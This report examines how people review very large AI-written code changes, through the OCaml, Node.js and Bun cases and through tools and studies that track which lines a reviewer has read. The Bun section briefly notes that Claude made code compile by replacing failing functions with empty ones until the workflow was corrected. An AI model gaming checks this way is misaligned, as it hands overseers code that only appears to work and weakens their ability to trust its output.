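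Reymont discussed the work in a thread on the OCaml forum, *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*. He wrote that he isn't a compiler developer by trade and approached the problem as a user whose needs nobody had addressed. In the pull request, he said he hadn't written any of the code but had guided the AI for several days. He answered one question about the code with "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it." The programmer joshua stein (2025) quoted both remarks and asked why people are like this.

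The maintainers declined the change. According to 21CTO, their reasons were copyright, a lack of reviewers, and a poor fit with the project's practices, which include discussing a design before submitting code.

Reading the change once at the pace Smart Bear recommends would take more than 30 hours. The reader would have to know the compiler well, because the author couldn't explain all of the change.

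Copyright is a separate problem that more careful reading of the code would not solve. The trading firm Jane Street publishes its own version of the language, OxCaml, which can already debug native programs on a Mac. An AI system might have reproduced parts of that code or someone else's. Reymont had an AI compare the submitted code with OxCaml's, and it reported substantial differences. This is weak evidence, because the maintainers would have had to trust one AI's account of another's sources.

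One person replied in the thread that people had known about the missing feature for years, and that the difficulty was finding a way to add it that the maintainers thought they could maintain after the merge. Reymont had heard that the project rejected a similar proposal in 2016, long before coding agents.

If Reymont had written every line by hand, the copyright question would largely have disappeared and he could have answered questions, but the maintainers would still have had 13,000 lines to read and maintain. Splitting the change into 30 parts would have let them spread out the reading, but every part would have had the same copyright and maintenance problems. The case therefore doesn't show that the maintainers would have accepted the feature with more time to review it.

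### Node.js: a trusted author and a petition

Node.js runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Matteo Collina, who sits on its technical steering committee, proposed a virtual file system, which lets a program use files that exist only in memory. He built it with the coding agent Claude Code over Christmas 2025.

Reports differ on the size of the Node.js pull request. Platformatic's *Why Node.js Needs a Virtual File System*, a post by Collina on his company's blog, gives almost 14,000 lines in 66 files. *The DCO Debate* (2026), the March 18 issue of his newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, gives almost 19,000 lines in about 80 files. InfoQ's *NodeJS Proposes Built-In Virtual File System, Sparking Debate Over AI-Generated Contributions* (2026) gives about 19,000 lines in 100 files. The pull request probably grew during review, in which case reviewers had to read thousands of lines added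 after they started.

Collina's role was quite different from Reymont's. He says he chose the architecture, designed the interface, corrected the AI's mistakes, and checked every line. He left the AI the repetitive parts, such as the three variants of every file operation, the tests, and the documentation.

One Node.js collaborator objected on legal grounds. Contributors sign the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) to certify that they have the right to submit their code. The collaborator argued that nobody can know this about AI-generated code, because the model may have learned from code under incompatible licences and can sometimes reproduce it. He compared it to copying protected code with a copy command, where using a tool doesn't make the copying legitimate. He also started a petition asking the steering committee to vote against AI-assisted development in the core project.

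Collina replied that whoever signs the certificate is responsible for the code, however they produced it. He cited the Linux kernel community, which created the certificate, and Red Hat, whose lawyers consider AI assistance compatible with the certificate if people disclose and oversee that assistance. The OpenJS Foundation, the legal body behind Node.js, consulted its own lawyers and had no objection. These arguments concern who is liable if the code turns out to belong to someone else, not how reviewers should read 19,000 lines.

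Fedor Indutny, who started the petition, discussed it on the programming forum Hacker News under the username indutny. He agreed with another commenter that AI-generated code reads well enough to pass a quick review while its mistakes in unusual cases go unnoticed. He added that reviewers also consider reputation, because someone with long experience and a deep understanding of the code is less likely to submit something careless.

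This last point helps Collina, who has plenty of experience. But reviewers trust him because of code he wrote himself, and this change was machine-written. Newman and colleagues' interviewees had the same difficulty with their colleagues' changes. Collina's assurance that he checked every line can make up for this only if reviewers believe he read 19,000 lines attentively.

The newsletter Node Weekly summarised the Reddit comments as largely supportive of AI but opposed to pull requests of more than 10,000 lines in general. This is one editor's impression of people who chose to comment, not a survey.

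In March the foundation promised to document its legal position, and the steering committee was due to vote. In May InfoQ still described the file system as a proposal. Contributors meeting in London discussed the wider shortage of reviewers (Node.js, 2026). They suggested enforcing code ownership so that collaborators take on more reviews, and letting working group members review without merge rights.

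### Bun: a million lines in eleven days

Bun also runs JavaScript outside the browser and includes several other tools for programmers. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how he had Claude translate it into the programming language Rust. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, so this is an employee's account of his company's product. Sumner merged the translation on May 14 and published the account on July 8.

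The old code was in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Bun kept crashing or wasting memory because the code released it twice, too early or never. The Rust compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner estimated that three engineers would need about a year to translate the 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and thought Bun couldn't pause other development for that long.

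Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the rules down in a document. A second document recorded how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. He read both, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

About 50 automated workflows did the work, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once. Typically, one copy wrote a piece of code, two others looked for errors in it, and another applied the corrections. Claude translated all the code before anyone tried to compile it, and the compiler then found about 16,000 errors. (The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* gives 1,600, which is probably a mistake, since Sumner repeats the higher figure.) The workflows fixed these errors and then the failing tests. Only days before the merge, Sumner had thought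 it very likely that all the code would be thrown out (Anderson 2026, *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*).

The final change added 1,009,272 lines. One person reading 400 lines an hour would need more than a year of full-time work to read them all. Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests, which are written in a third language and so could check both versions. On one Linux system, the tests made almost 1.4 million checks. In the first complete run, 972 test files had failures, and two days later 23 did. Sumner merged the change when all the tests passed on every platform, after confirming that they were really running. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

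The AI reviewers couldn't see the reasoning of the copy of Claude that wrote the code. One of them noticed that some new code, which compiled and looked plausible, freed memory that a library was still using. Sumner checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies and read much of the code himself, comparing it with the Zig original. When the process went wrong, he corrected the workflow, including the AI's instructions, instead of fixing individual functions. At one point, for example, Claude was making code compile by replacing the functions that caused errors with empty ones.

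Sumner could also test the new version in real use before its general release. Claude Code runs on Bun, and its versions since June 17 have included the translation. Willison (2026) examined his copy of Claude Code and found the number of a then-unreleased Bun version. Prisma, which uses Bun, repeated a test in which the old version kept using more memory until the system stopped it. The new version's memory use stayed at roughly 118 megabytes.

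### What has gone wrong at Bun since

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, faults that the translation had introduced, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In simplified form, one of them was this:

```
// Zig: the program always calls insertStale
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);

// Rust: the released version leaves out the whole line
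debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

The line checks a function's result, but the function also has to run because it adds a file to a list. In Rust, `debug_assert!` exists only in versions built for testing, so released versions never added the file and some web pages failed to update while a programmer was editing them. A person comparing the two lines might have approved them as a faithful translation unless they knew this detail of Rust and noticed that the function did more than return a number.

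Another regression would have been easier for an attentive reader to find. Claude had set a limit of 64 where the original allowed 2,048, and had commented that the value was a placeholder until a later phase. The placeholder stayed in, and large projects hit the lower limit.

A more serious report came within days of the merge. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a summary of the report, one function discarded the information that Rust uses to tell how long memory remains valid, so the compiler would not object if other code used memory that the program had already released. The move to Rust was supposed to prevent this kind of mistake. Developers pointed out that it would cause trouble only when the function was used in specific ways, and someone proposed marking the function as unsafe, which warns programmers that they have to check its use themselves.

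Version 1.4.0, the first general release with the Rust code, came out in August. Two weeks later, Sumner's release notes, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), listed 202 fixed issues. At least 13 were regressions in 1.4.0, such as network requests that were abandoned too early and a folder-deletion command that failed. The notes don't attribute any of them to the translation. Other work may have caused some, since version 1.4.0 also added browser automation, image processing and compatibility with a newer version of Node.js (jarred, ciro and colleagues, *Bun 1.4*, 2026).

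The count of thirty-odd regressions in a million lines includes only the defects that someone noticed and reported, so it may understate the total. The old code also had bugs. By July, Sumner had counted 128 in the last Zig version that were fixed in the new one, though some of those fixes came from work done after the translation.

### Asking for smaller pieces

Many programmers would refuse to review changes like these. In February 2026, the Hacker News post *GitHub "Lines Viewed" extension to keep you sane reviewing long AI PRs* (somesortofthing) presented a tool that counts the lines a reviewer has viewed. A commenter, crote, asked why anyone would want it, and wrote that reviewers have always rejected huge changes as unreadable and should be even stricter when an AI wrote the code. In crote's view, the author should split the change into small, self-contained steps and explain each one.

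Another commenter, rokkamokka, was undecided. A new feature sometimes needs about 2,000 lines in 10 to 20 files, and the parts may not run without each other. If different people review the parts, perhaps nobody sees the whole feature. The planted-defect experiment on splitting was too small to show whether the benefits outweigh this risk.

The tool's author replied that he was reviewing pull requests he had written himself, and agreed that crote's concern was valid in a real organisation. But he could also have asked his agent to split the pull requests. Splitting 2,000 finished lines may take a person a day, so colleagues hesitate to ask. An agent can do it quickly, so reviewers can more easily justify refusing to review a large change that an agent wrote, provided someone checks that each part works.

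In a separate Hacker News thread, philippta asked how to review a 9,000-line change with 63 new files for a supposedly simple service. Most early commenters recommended rejecting it or asking for a series of smaller changes, though one made an exception for large migrations. Bun's translation was such a migration, and its parts were of little use separately. Sumner had decided against translating gradually because that would require temporary code to connect the old parts with the new.

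Refusing a change also makes the author responsible for understanding it. In *AI-generated enhancements and examples for StaticCompiler.jl*, a discussion about a Julia tool, a maintainer closed a large AI-written change and invited the author to submit a separate change for each purpose. He asked the author to review and understand the code first, because he could generate 20,000 unreviewed lines with fake tests himself. Much of what a project gains from a contributor is their checking of the code, since anyone can have an agent write it.

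Bristowe, in *Code review is theater now*, doubts that splitting a large change into smaller ones solves the problem. He asks whether 4,000 changes of ten lines are any better than one of 40,000 lines, since a reviewer can read each of them and still not know whether the whole is right. This is a good objection to splitting a change mechanically, but it is weaker against crote's version, in which each part has its own purpose and explanation.

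### Reading one commit at a time

A commit is a saved step in a branch's history. If the author arranges the commits well, a reviewer can read them in order, for instance a function's move to another file, then the change to its behaviour. The commits stay in one pull request, so the reviewer can still see how they fit together.

An agent's commits may only record the order in which it worked. Bun's translation had 6,502 commits, not counting merges, and one of them added 137,576 lines. Many early commits contained broken code that Claude later rewrote, so someone reading them in order would have examined mistakes that were no longer there. The author or the agent would first have to reorganize the history into steps meant for a reader.

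The order can also change during the review. Authors often rebase a branch, rewriting its commits to start from a newer version of the main copy. In *Rejecting AI-generated code*, a later thread on the OCaml forum, a maintainer describes having to start a review from scratch after a contributor rebased a whole pull request. A rebase is sometimes necessary, but leaving it until the end of the review lets the reviewer keep their place.

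### Staging hunks on the reviewer's own computer

A reviewer can also download the branch and use Git to keep track of what they have read. Git has a staging area, where programmers normally collect the changes they want in their next commit. A reviewer can use it as a list of finished hunks instead:

```
git switch --detach origin/their-branch          # open the author's version
git reset -N $(git merge-base origin/main HEAD)  # keep the files, undo the commits
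git add -p                                       # go through the hunks one by one
git diff                                         # show what is still unread
```

The second command makes the whole pull request look like the reviewer's own unfinished work. The third displays each hunk with a prompt to stage it, and the reviewer answers yes after reading the hunk. If the author later corrects something, the reviewer can copy the new files over the old ones, and the last command will then show only what differs from the lines already staged. After a rebase, that command will also show any changes colleagues have made in the meantime.

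The main advantage may be that the reviewer has the whole program available. In the discount example, they could search for the callers, open the checkout page and type in a wrong code to see it crash. But colleagues can't see this record, and comments still have to go into the pull request on GitHub.

### Asking the author for a guide

A reviewer who can't work out where to start can ask the author which files matter, in what order to read them, and why the change takes the form it does. Collina suggests asking whether contributors can explain the design, respond to feedback without asking the AI again, and maintain the code a year from now. Reymont's reply about the AI's decision would have failed the second question, so asking for this explanation might have ended that review before anyone read 13,000 lines.

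The author may have the AI write the guide too, and it could be as vague as the AI-written descriptions in Rahman and colleagues' survey. A guide can also steer reviewers away from what the author overlooked, an old worry about the annotations at Cisco.

Bun's porting rules avoid part of this problem because Sumner and Claude wrote them before the code. A reader can judge a rule once and then look for places where the translation breaks it, which is much less work than judging every line from scratch. This suits a translation, where the same patterns occur thousands of times. In a new feature like Collina's file system, it might work for the repetitive file operations, but it wouldn't work for the architecture.

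### Reading the riskiest parts

A reviewer can also read some parts closely and skim the rest, as more than half of the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey do. The case for this is strongest when there is too much code to read it all closely. By July, about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were in blocks marked unsafe, where the compiler can't guarantee that the code uses memory correctly. One person could read those lines in about 70 hours at the Cisco pace.

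But someone has to decide in advance what is risky. The four regressions Sumner describes in detail are the line that disappears from released versions, the limit of 64, a crash on text with an odd number of bytes, and a stray letter in some printed names. None of them involves an obviously dangerous operation, and a reviewer who concentrated on the unsafe blocks would probably have missed all four.

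Risk also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which a reviewer can't tell from the code alone. In the discount example, the same four changed lines cause both an outage at the checkout page and a wrong message on the page for support staff, and the outage would hurt the shop more. Selecting by risk works better if the reviewer looks at what uses the code before deciding to skim it.

### Whether a person has to read everything

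The Linux kernel community has strict rules for AI-generated code. As Collina summarises them, the person who submits the code must review all of it, check the licensing, disclose the AI's help and sign for the code. An AI agent may not sign. By signing, the submitter accepts responsibility for the code, but the rules don't require a second person to read every line.

Bristowe argues that projects should stop treating human approval as their protection against bugs. He thinks review is good for sharing knowledge and catching design mistakes, but hopeless for finding every bug in 40,000 lines. He wants the automated steps that build, test and release a program to check the code instead, whoever wrote it. His employer, Octopus Deploy, sells tools for releasing software and stands to gain if people agree. He also cites figures from Faros AI that put the rise in incidents per pull request at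 242.7%, but these could equally support stricter human review.

Bristowe also argues that AI review can't replace human review, because the reviewing model has the same blind spots as the one that wrote the code. At Bun, copies of Claude found mistakes that other copies had made, which partly contradicts him, but they also missed at least 19 regressions.

The two positions are easier to reconcile for Bun than for OCaml or Node.js. Bun had an unusually good substitute for reading the code, because the old program showed what the new one should do and its tests existed before Claude wrote any of the Rust. Those tests could be incomplete, but Claude couldn't have built its own misunderstandings into them. OCaml's debugging support and Node.js's file system were new features. Tests written by the agent that wrote the code can repeat its misunderstandings, so a person has to establish what the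 program is supposed to do.

That person may not need to read every line. They could write the tests themselves, or read the agent's tests closely and the rest of the code selectively. The kernel's rule is simple and leaves someone who can answer questions and repair the code later, but it's hard to check whether people follow it. A signature shows who is responsible for 19,000 lines, but a contributor can sign without having read them.

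## GitHub's "Viewed" box and the tools that count lines

According to *Mark files as viewed* (2019), GitHub's announcement of its "Viewed" box, reviewing a huge pull request can take hours, and reviewers forget where they left off. They can use Git's staging area to keep track of their progress on their own computers. They have also been able to do this on GitHub's website since July 1, 2019, when GitHub added the box to every file in a pull request.

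### How the box works

The reviewer opens the list of changed files, reads one and ticks the "Viewed" box in its header. GitHub then collapses the file and updates the count of viewed and remaining files at the top of the pull request. If the author later changes the file, GitHub removes the mark and displays a "Changed since last view" badge. The other marks stay, so the reviewer can return days later and continue with the unmarked files.

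GitHub marks a file as viewed only when the reviewer ticks its box. It doesn't check whether they scrolled through the file, and they can approve the pull request without ticking any boxes.

GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* advises reviewers to examine one file at a time and mark each one when they finish it. This works well for defects visible within a single file, but less well for the delocalized defects in the jEdit experiment, which reviewers could find only by combining several parts of the code. When a reviewer reaches a call to a function defined in a file they have already marked, that file has collapsed, and they have to reopen it or rely on memory. They could leave the file unmarked until they have read the calls, but then the progress count would understate what they had read.

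The count can also be misleading because it counts every file equally. Suppose a pull request changes 1,000 lines in ten files, with 387 of those lines in one file and 613 spread across the other nine. The table compares GitHub's count with two alternatives, one that adds up the lines in marked files and one that would mark each line separately.

| What has happened | Files marked | Lines in marked files | Lines marked one by one |
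|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has read the nine smaller files | 90% | 61% | 61% |
| They have also read 200 lines of the large file | 90% | 61% | 81% |
| They have read only the large file | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| They have read everything, and the author then corrects one line in the large file | 90% | 61% | 99.9% |

In the first row, the last file would take almost an hour to review at Smart Bear's pace of 400 lines an hour, though a reviewer who sees 90% might expect to finish in a few minutes. In the last row, the reviewer has one new line to read, but GitHub's count falls as far as if they had never opened the large file.

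### Marks in Gerrit, GitLab and Reviewable

Other review tools mark files differently. GitLab, a rival of GitHub that calls pull requests merge requests, compared several of these tools in late 2020 while designing its own version of the feature. According to GitLab's *Mark changes to files as "reviewed" in merge requests*, Gerrit marked a file as soon as the reviewer opened it, and Microsoft's Azure DevOps let reviewers mark a whole directory at once. In both tools, as on GitHub, only the reviewer could see the marks.

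Automatic marking in Gerrit seems to have had few users. In *Quick Survey* (January 2022), a thread on Gerrit's mailing list, a Google employee asked who relied on it. The employee called the whole feature of marking files as reviewed "generally questionable", but was asking only about the automatic marks. Adrià Vilanova Martínez, who used them, replied that he found the feature very useful. He reads the trivial files first and then picks from the unread ones until none are left. Opening a trivial file is practically the same as reading it, so an automatic mark does little harm there, but on the 387-line file it would be very weak evidence that anyone had read it.

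GitLab's proposal also shows that some reviewers did want a record of what they had read. They had been collapsing finished files by hand to keep track, but GitLab didn't keep those files collapsed when the reviewers came back. GitLab's user research concluded that reviewers need to track their progress. This is better evidence of demand than Newman and colleagues' survey, which didn't offer tracking as an option.

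The first version of GitLab's feature stored "viewed" marks in the reviewer's browser, so they would not have carried over to another computer. According to GitLab's *Mark files as viewed*, the developers identified each file by its blob ID, which Git computes from the file's contents. If the contents change, the ID changes too and the old mark no longer matches the file, so the tool doesn't need to work out what changed.

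This method clears some marks unnecessarily. Suppose a reviewer has marked the file containing the discount function as viewed. A colleague then merges an unrelated correction to another part of that file into the main branch, and the author rebases the pull request. The file loses its mark because its contents have changed, even though the pull request still changes the same four lines.

GitLab introduced the marks in version 13.9 and made them a permanent feature in 14.3, according to its *Changes tab in merge requests*. GitLab's current documentation, *Changes in merge requests*, describes one box per file, which stays ticked until the file's contents change or the reviewer clears it. Bitbucket Cloud works the same way and also has a progress bar, according to Atlassian's *Stay focused by marking PR files as reviewed*.

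Reviewable, a separate tool for reviewing GitHub pull requests, keeps more detailed records. According to its *Code review files*, Reviewable stores a mark for each file, revision and reviewer, where a revision is a snapshot of one or more commits. When the author adds a revision, existing marks stay with the earlier revisions, and the reviewer can display only what has changed since. Reviewable keeps old revisions even after a rebase removes them from the pull request, so the reviewer can still compare the new code with what they read. That would have helped the maintainer on the OCaml forum who had to start again after a rebase.

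Reviewable keeps a reviewer's marks private until they publish their review. Colleagues can then see who has read which files, so they can divide up a long pull request. One setting skips files that a colleague has already started on, another suggests any file that nobody has read in its latest version, and a third suggests every file the reviewer hasn't personally read. The first two save time, but one person may read a function while another reads its callers.

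According to Reviewable, a mark means only that the reviewer went through that revision and added their comments, and the file may not be ready to merge. Its file count also includes a virtual file that lists the commits, so the ten-file pull request would have eleven files to mark.

### Counting lines instead of files

Two browser extensions with almost the same name add a count of lines to GitHub's review page. The older one, last updated in August 2024, replaces GitHub's file count. Its Chrome Web Store listing, *GitHub Lines Viewed*, gives the example of a reviewer near the end of a review who opens the last file and finds another 387 lines of changes. The newer one, which somesortofthing released in February 2026 to help with long AI-written pull requests, shows the line count next to GitHub's file count. It shows added and removed lines separately unless the reviewer combines them.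 A third extension, listed in the Chrome Web Store as *PR Review Tracker* and updated in October 2025, shows how many lines remain.

These extensions change how progress is counted, but the reviewer still ticks GitHub's "Viewed" boxes, so a half-read file still counts as unread, as in the second row of the table.

Counting lines gives a better idea of the time left than counting files if all lines take about equally long to read, but often they don't. Suppose the tenth file is a lock file, which records the exact versions of the packages a project uses. GitLab collapses lock files and other generated files by default because they rarely need review. If only that file is unread, the file count of 90% would reflect the remaining work better than the line count of 61%. A reviewer could also tick the lock file first and reach 39% of lines with one click.

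Removed lines cause the same problem. If the pull request deletes the tenth file, all 387 of its lines are removals, and the reviewer may only need to check that nothing else uses them. The newer extension's separate figures would at least show that the unread lines are all removals.

### auditview: a mark on each line

The program auditview tracks which lines of a codebase a person has marked as reviewed. Its maker presents it as a remedy for "vibe-coded" projects, which people build quickly by having an AI write the code. According to the PyPI page *auditview*, users mark lines as reviewed, add notes and flag problems until coverage reaches 100%, and can then announce the project as "AI-generated, 100% reviewed by human".

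Marks on lines need a way to survive edits, because inserting one line moves all the lines below it. Suppose a reviewer has marked the three lines on the left, and the author then adds a line at the top:

```
Before                            After
1  row = table.get(code)          1  code = code.upper()
2  if row is None:                2  row = table.get(code)
3      return 0                   3  if row is None:
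                                  4      return 0
```

If the tool stored line numbers, lines 1 to 3 would stay marked. The new line would count as read, although nobody had seen it, and `return 0` would count as unread. auditview ties each mark to the line's text and moves it to the line's new position, so lines 2 to 4 would be marked here, leaving line 1 unmarked. If it can't tell where a line has gone, for example because the file now has two identical copies of it, it drops the mark.

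According to PyPI, a line is therefore "never falsely marked as reviewed". That is true of the line's text, but a change elsewhere can alter what the line does. If the shop stores its discount codes in lower case, the new line 1 makes every lookup fail, and every customer loses their discount. The reviewer would see one unmarked line and three marked ones, and would have to realise that the new line changes what the others do. GitHub would have cleared the mark on the whole file, which means more rereading but prompts the reviewer to look at all four lines again.

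The coverage figure is the number of reviewed lines divided by the number of countable lines. Blank lines don't count, and users can choose to exclude lines that contain only comments. But in the file-order experiment, reviewers could find the corner-case defect only by comparing the code with its documentation, so with comments excluded, someone could skip them and reach 100% without being able to find the defect.

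The denominator also covers the whole codebase, not just one pull request. If a project has 20,000 countable lines, someone who reads all 1,000 lines that a pull request adds has covered 5% of the project. Reading all of it would take 50 hours at Smart Bear's pace. The maker plans to let users save a fully reviewed version as a trusted starting point and then read only what differs from it. Deleted lines are no longer in the files, so the percentage doesn't reflect whether anyone considered their removal.

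### line-review: finished files and marked problems

The terminal program line-review displays one file at a time and doesn't record which lines someone has read. According to PyPI's *line-review*, the user can label a line as "Problem" or "Re-review" and add a note, but can only mark a whole file as "Done".

When the reviewer marks a file as Done, the program saves a copy of it. If the file changes, it goes back to the unreviewed list, and the program highlights the lines added since then. The reviewer can also hide most of the unchanged code. This handles the case in the last row of the table better than GitHub's count does, because the reviewer can go straight to the one corrected line. Editing a line removes its label. If a line only moves, its label moves with it, and the program uses the surrounding code to tell identical lines apart.

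A user can mark a file as Done without opening it, and a second click extends the mark to a whole range. PyPI recommends this for a directory the user doesn't intend to read. It's practical, but deliberately skipped files and carefully read ones then look the same in the record.

Deleted files don't count towards completion either. A change could remove a file of permission checks, and line-review would still open its final report once the user had marked every remaining file. The report lists skipped files, so a careful reader could notice the omission. Where lines have been deleted from a remaining file, line-review shows a small banner, but the user can't label it.

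### seendiff: code that appeared on the screen

The free, open-source program seendiff was launched on August 29, 2026, on Product Hunt, a website for announcing new products. According to the copy of the announcement on hunted.space (2026), it records which code in a diff the reviewer has seen, without requiring a click, and separately records which blocks the reviewer has marked as reviewed. It can also have the coding agent walk the reviewer through the change the agent made.

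Automatic marks save reviewers from recording what they have read, and catch files they scrolled past without noticing. But the program can detect only what the screen displayed. One commenter objected that a hunk they skimmed for two seconds and one they reasoned through are both marked "seen", although the risks are quite different on a 900-line diff written by an agent. The commenter wanted the tool to also record why the reviewer was satisfied.

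The separate mark for reviewed blocks partly addresses this. A reviewer could use "seen" to list places not to forget and "reviewed" for places they have thought about. This helps only if they keep to the distinction, which means clicking on every block of a long change, a chore that automatic tracking was supposed to remove. The announcement also doesn't give a minimum time for code to count as seen.

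### LineageLens: grading the depth of a review

LineageLens tries to distinguish skimming from careful reading by measuring time. It is an extension for the code editor VS Code that links AI-written code to its origin. According to Product Hunt's *Lineage Lens*, whenever an AI inserts four or more lines, it saves the prompt that produced them. PulseAugur's *LineageLens introduces 'depth_signal' to verify AI code reviews*, an AI-written summary of a post by the maker, says the tool also logs the lines reviewed and the time spent per line, and uses both to grade a review as shallow, adequate or deep. The summary gives no cut-offs between the grades.

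At Smart Bear's pace, a reviewer spends nine seconds on each line. The maker's post opens with a pull request that adds 340 lines to a file that handles logins, which would take 51 minutes to review at that pace. A reviewer who opened it and left for a 45-minute lunch would average about eight seconds a line, unless the tool leaves out time away from the keyboard. An average also doesn't show how the time was divided among the lines. Someone who studied 20 lines for half an hour and skimmed the other 320 in four minutes would average six seconds a line, the same as someone who read all 340 at a steady speed in 34 minutes.

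Time per line can identify reviews that were too fast to be careful, such as one that covers 340 lines in 20 seconds, but a slow review can still miss defects. In the file-order experiment, most participants missed the defect in the last file, although they had that file on screen for about six seconds or more per line on average. LineageLens could at best show that a reviewer had enough time to understand the code.

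The maker wants to use such records as evidence for other people. Praveen writes in *Your Code Review Process Is Verbal* that a closed pull request proves only that someone clicked "Approve". LineageLens can therefore issue signed certificates that AI-written code met a team's rules, such as a maximum risk score and which models are allowed. The rule that a person must have reviewed the code is off by default. When a team turns it on, the certificate requires the status "approved". Praveen doesn't mention the depth grade among the rules, so the certificate would rely on the same kind of click that he criticises.

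When auditors rely on such a record, reviewers also have a reason to inflate it. A reviewer who sets a false private mark on GitHub mainly misleads themselves, so they have little to gain. Published marks and graded reviews can help colleagues divide work, but a reviewer in a hurry can look careful by leaving a file open.

### Marks that stay too long

GitHub clears a file's mark only when that file changes, but a change in one file can break another. Suppose the pull request in the discount example also changes the wording of the checkout page. The reviewer reads the checkout page while unknown codes still return 0, sees that the price calculation works, and marks the file. The author then adds a commit that makes the discount function return `None` for those codes instead. The checkout page now crashes, but GitHub clears only the mark on the function's file and leaves the checkout page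 collapsed and marked.

A tool could reduce this problem by also clearing the marks on files that use the changed function. According to their makers' descriptions, none of the tools covered here does this. Reviewers can do it by hand. Code with Hugo's *Github Pull Request Review* (2020) includes a line of code that clears all the marks in a pull request at once. It presents the marks as a way to avoid rereading everything whenever one file changes, and the code as a way to start over when many small changes have added up.

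### Marks made in bulk

Reviewers can also mark all files at once. *Marking All Files in a GitHub Pull Request as Viewed* (2023) provided scripts for this, but they stopped working when GitHub changed the review page in September or October 2025. Reviewable has a button to mark every file and an option to undo it, though it disables the button under some conditions.

Refined GitHub, a browser extension that adds features to the site, marked files as viewed when the reviewer approved the pull request. In *`mark-files-as-viewed` does not mark files loaded asynchronously*, lukaszklis, who had introduced this feature, reported a bug in it. GitHub loads a long list of files in stages, so if a reviewer approved without scrolling to the end, the files that hadn't loaded stayed unmarked. As a record of reading, the status of those files was the most accurate in the pull request, since the reviewer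 could not have seen them on that page.

A reviewer who has just approved a pull request may mark files as viewed in bulk so that GitHub's badges show which ones change afterwards. Someone who has read the code in their own editor may do it so that the website reflects that. But a completed progress bar can then mean several things, and a colleague who sees only the bar cannot tell which applies.

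### Who uses these tools, and whether they work

Few figures on the newer tools are available, and most of them measure interest, not use.

| Tool | Latest known date | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Lines Viewed (older extension) | August 2024 | none found |
| PR Review Tracker | October 2025 | none found |
| Github Lines Viewed (newer extension) | February 2026 | 79 users |
| LineageLens | May 2026 | 10 followers on Product Hunt |
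| seendiff | August 2026 | 143 upvotes on Product Hunt |
| auditview, version 0.1.2 | undated | none found |
| line-review, version 0.2.1 | undated | none found |

The count of 79 users comes from *Github Lines Viewed* (2026), a page on Chromeboard, a directory of browser extensions. The upvote count for seendiff comes from a later copy of its launch page on hunted.space, and an upvote means only that someone liked the announcement. With so few users, the makers could hardly have collected enough code reviews to measure an effect on defects.

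GitHub has far more users and might have the data, but in its launch announcement it described the box as a way to track progress and made no claim about defects. The makers of the newer tools have not published any comparison of reviewers with and without the marks. The maker of line-review does describe automated tests, but these check that clicks land on the right line and that the program saves its marks.

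## Eye-tracking and review-coverage studies

Searches of the research literature found no direct test of whether marking files or lines as viewed helps reviewers find more defects, though an unpublished company trial or a study that uses other terms could exist. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists earlier review experiments, including two on other aids. One involved 183 students who used review tools with or without game-like features, and the other involved 11 people and a tool that shows what else in a program a change could affect.

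*GAZEAIDE* (Albarazi, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing in the research literature to automatic line marks, a prototype from the code-editor company JetBrains. The prototype uses a webcam to estimate which lines a programmer looks at and for how long. It can tint lines the programmer has looked at, or fade finished blocks and restore them when the programmer returns. Albarazi and colleagues present these displays as possible conditions for future experiments. They ran no study with participants and haven't yet checked whether the webcam assigns looks to the right line during ordinary reading.

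According to *GazePrinter* (2026), a paper about showing novices where experts looked, Cheng and colleagues built a prototype that draws connections between the code under review and related code, and reported that it made reviewers more efficient. Albarazi and colleagues describe what appears to be the same system as one that highlights lines live to show reviewers each other's gaze. The result therefore can't be credited to the highlighting alone. Efficiency usually takes time into account, so reviewers may have worked faster without finding a larger share of the defects.

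### What a mark could change

The claim that reviewers can't find defects in lines they haven't read is easy to confuse with the claim that marking lines as read helps them find more defects.

The first claim is almost true by definition, though someone who runs the checkout page in the discount example can discover the crash without reading the faulty function. The second claim is about how people behave, and it doesn't follow from the first. To see why, split the detection rate into two parts:

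detection rate = share of defects that are in lines the reviewer read × share of those defects that the reviewer recognised

Viewed marks can directly raise only the first part, by reminding reviewers of lines they forgot to read. The table assumes that reviewers recognise 35% of the defects in the code they read, roughly the detection rate for the two larger jEdit changes.

| Situation | Defects in lines read | Recognised | Detection rate |
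|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer forgets a few files | 90% | 35% | 31.5% |
| Marks lead the reviewer to read those files too | 100% | 35% | 35% |
| The reviewer reads them too, but hurries through everything | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| The reviewer forgets half of a very long change | 50% | 35% | 17.5% |

Marks can add at most 3.5 percentage points to the detection rate of a reviewer who forgets only a few files, and the gain disappears if the reviewer reads everything slightly faster to fit in the extra files. They could double the rate for a reviewer who loses track of half the change. So marks might be useless for ordinary pull requests and valuable for the largest ones.

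Finding delocalized defects depends more on complete reading. If a reviewer reads 90% of the lines and a defect involves two unrelated places, the chance that the reviewer has read both is only 81% (0.9 × 0.9).

### Following the eye from line to line

Eye-tracking can show whether finding defects is related to how much of the code reviewers read, or how they read it. *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement* (Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues, 2006) describes a system that records which line a reviewer is looking at. A camera measures the position of the gaze on the screen up to 30 times a second. The program converts this to a line number by subtracting the position of the text box, dividing by the line height, and correcting for scrolling, so a line keeps the same number wherever it appears on the screen.

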